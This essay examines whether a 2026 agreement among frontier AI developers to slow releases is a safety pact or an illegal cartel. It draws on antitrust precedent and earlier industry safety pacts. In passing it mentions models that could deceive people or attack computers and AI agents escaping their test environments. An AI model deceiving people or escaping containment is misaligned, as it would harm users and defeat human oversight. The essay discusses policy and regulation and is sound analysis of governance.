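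An agreement between two AI laboratories to end a dangerous race has the same form as an agreement between two bakers to end a price war. In both cases, rivals promise not to do something that would win them customers, and the agreements differ only in their effects on other people.

Suppose three developers agree to release their next models six months late. Together they gain $10 billion, because they save more on computing than they lose in sales, while their customers lose $15 billion worth of better service. If the delay does nothing for safety, the agreement is an ordinary cartel that leaves society $5 billion worse off. But if a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the agreement is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change. The companies gain $10 billion either way, so their eagerness to sign would not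 show whether the agreement was an ordinary cartel or a worthwhile safety measure.

Rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had legitimate reasons to hold technical meetings about the cleaning equipment, but they also used the meetings to agree on the size of the cleaning fluid tanks. The companies that signed the White House accord will be meeting too, and could settle on whichever safety standard costs them least.

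### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics of the technology industry worry about any rule that its largest companies help write. Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against technology monopolies, argues in *The Internet Con* (2023) that a handful of companies can easily agree on what they want from regulators, while hundreds of small ones cannot. Mancur Olson thought small groups were better at lobbying for much the same reason. AI has so few frontier developers that it is clearly the kind of industry Doctorow has in mind.

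Safety rules can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the main threat to start-ups. Their firm invests in AI start-ups and would lose money if new rules held those companies back, but this does not affect the cost comparison.

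Chinese state media make the charge about countries as well as companies. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, as saying that the leaders want to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper also notes that Anthropic kept buying computing power while calling for a slowdown, including deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale. Amodei also wants to keep American limits on chip sales to China. The newspaper is not a neutral source, since it promotes Chinese models as the open alternative. Still, a slowdown at the frontier combined with limits on chips would probably keep today's leaders ahead for longer, whatever its effect on safety.

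In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's proposal regulatory capture. Two weeks later, Sacks praised the White House accord, although it lets six established companies develop safety standards for their own industry.

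Amodei answers that pacing does not mean halting progress, and that nobody would have known how to use a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so there was little to study. Researchers can now study those failures directly, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also notes that Anthropic, acting alone, has started working with embedded evaluators, and he says it has given up revenue many times to follow its mission.

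His request for a law is the most persuasive part of this defence, because a secret cartel doesn't usually ask for inspectors or invite Congress to write its rules. But companies often lobby openly for protection too, as steel producers do for limits on imports, so asking in public doesn't prove good motives. It would help if the rules applied only to the most powerful models, because a small company that builds an app on someone else's model would then avoid most of the cost.

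Share prices offer a rough test of the cartel theory. A cartel should make its members more profitable, so investors who expected one should have bought their shares. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. But Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet publicly traded, and many of the listed AI companies sell chips or data-centre equipment. A slowdown would hurt those suppliers even if it enriched the developers, so the fall is only weak evidence against the charge.

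### What American law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal without asking about their effects. For most others, they weigh how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. They do not normally count a benefit that comes from having less competition.

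The Supreme Court applied this principle to safety in 1978. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not consider whether competition was bad for safety. The precedent is awkward for AI companies because they make a similar argument, that competing too hard is dangerous.

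Trump's signature would not necessarily protect the companies either. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials gives no immunity and that only Congress can grant it.

The courts have long allowed rivals to lobby jointly for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to a company slowing down by itself. According to Huamani, their complaint is that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

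The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives publicly praising an idea on the same day may not amount to one. Each could have decided separately that support was wise after the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs must also show harm, which is harder if the talks have had little effect, and it is not clear that anyone has slowed down. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Global Times, noted that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work when Amodei called for a slower industry.

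The threat of such lawsuits could still discourage companies from discussing even modest safety measures. Amodei wanted the government to mediate their talks "or at least enable" them. Congress could pass an exemption, or regulators could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge.

Regulators have issued such guidance before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not use the exchanges to discuss prices or business plans. Similar guidance could cover reports of AI agents that escape their test environments. Guidance allowing a shared limit on capability would be harder to write, because the limit would directly reduce the capability that customers can buy. Regulators also cannot stop private plaintiffs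 from suing, so a law would protect an agreement to slow down much better than guidance would.

### How older industry pacts worked

American nuclear operators have run one of the most successful safety pacts between companies. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects and rates each plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The executives have good reason to care about one another's plants, because a serious accident at one could turn the public against them all.

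INPO also has a federal regulator behind it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers did little about INPO's criticism for years. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

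The plants became much more reliable after 1979, although tougher regulation and growing experience also contributed. INPO had another advantage that AI developers lack. Most utilities were local monopolies when they founded it, so a company in Georgia gained no customers when a plant in Pennsylvania shut down. The utilities could therefore describe their mistakes to one another without helping a competitor. An AI developer that admits a problem with its new model may lose customers to the company that inspects it.

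The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association made the programme a condition of membership in the late 1980s. Members promised to pollute less and prevent accidents, but at first they faced no outside inspection and no explicit penalty for breaking the promise.

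Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using factories' reports of their toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme may not have caused this, since members differed from other companies in ways the data might not capture, but the finding is strong evidence that joining did not guarantee better performance. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions, because careless companies can join for the good reputation and change very little.

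Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. The difference is probably because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment, while fumes mostly harm the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, the White House accord might reduce embarrassing failures, such as unintended hacking, more than rare catastrophes.

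The American sugar cartel is a warning about agreements that last too long. Congress set up its quotas to help producers through the Depression. In *Cartels Destroy Productivity*, Bridgman, Qi and Schmitz (2015) found that the cartel's rules distorted both how factories operated and where they were located. As a result, beet factories got less sugar from each ton of beets over the cartel's lifetime. An earlier version of the study estimated that this lost productivity did many times as much harm as the higher prices. An AI pact that divided up customers could lead to similar waste and would not make models any safer.

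### Telling a safety limit from a cartel

A limit aimed at safety should apply only to the dangerous activity. For example, developers could agree not to let AI systems run AI research without human approval, and still compete on price, reliability and service. An agreement on prices or customers could not be justified on safety grounds. Agreements on release dates are harder to judge, because delaying a model can protect the public or just prolong developers' easy profits.

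The older pacts and the accord differ in how they deal with companies that break the rules and with outsiders.

| Pact | Who checks the members | What a violator risks | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Other operators, with a regulator behind them | Higher insurance costs, or a shutdown by the regulator | None beyond the federal licence they need anyway |
| Responsible Care in its early years | The members themselves | Very little | None |
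| Sugar cartel | The government | Legal penalties | Quotas kept many out |
| White House accord | Internal teams and an outside auditor | Embarrassment | None so far |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help rival developers trust one another. They could also limit what rivals learn about each other. Developers who exchanged training plans and release dates directly would have most of what they needed to run a cartel. An evaluator could instead receive those plans in confidence and announce only whether each company had kept to the agreed limit. The evaluators would have to be independent, because a company that can replace its evaluator can put pressure on it, much as drivers did with the garages that tested their cars.

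Penalties make an agreement to slow down credible, but cartels also punish members who break their agreements, so it matters who imposes the penalty. A regulator can fine a developer under published rules, and the developer can appeal to a court. If the companies enforced the agreement themselves, they might ask Nvidia to stop selling chips to any developer that broke it. That could work very well, but it would be a group boycott, and the companies could just as easily use it to punish a rival for charging lower prices.

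Open entry is the best protection against market sharing, but it makes any private agreement to slow down harder to sustain. Outsiders who ignore the limit will eventually catch up with the companies that keep to it, and those companies will then want to abandon it. If the members prevent this by keeping outsiders out of the market, they have formed a cartel. A law avoids both problems because it can let anyone build a frontier model while holding every developer to the same limit. New entrants would still increase the number of companies racing, which several of the formal models predict would be dangerous, so the limit would have to be strict enough to work in a larger industry.

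An expiry date makes supporters defend the agreement again once circumstances have changed. A limit that developers need in 2027 could be pointless in 2032 if researchers have found a reliable way to control powerful AI. But the sugar cartel shows that a date is not enough by itself. Congress passed the cartel's laws as temporary measures to deal with an emergency, then renewed them repeatedly, with encouragement from the producers who benefited. It let them lapse at the end of 1974, after forty years.
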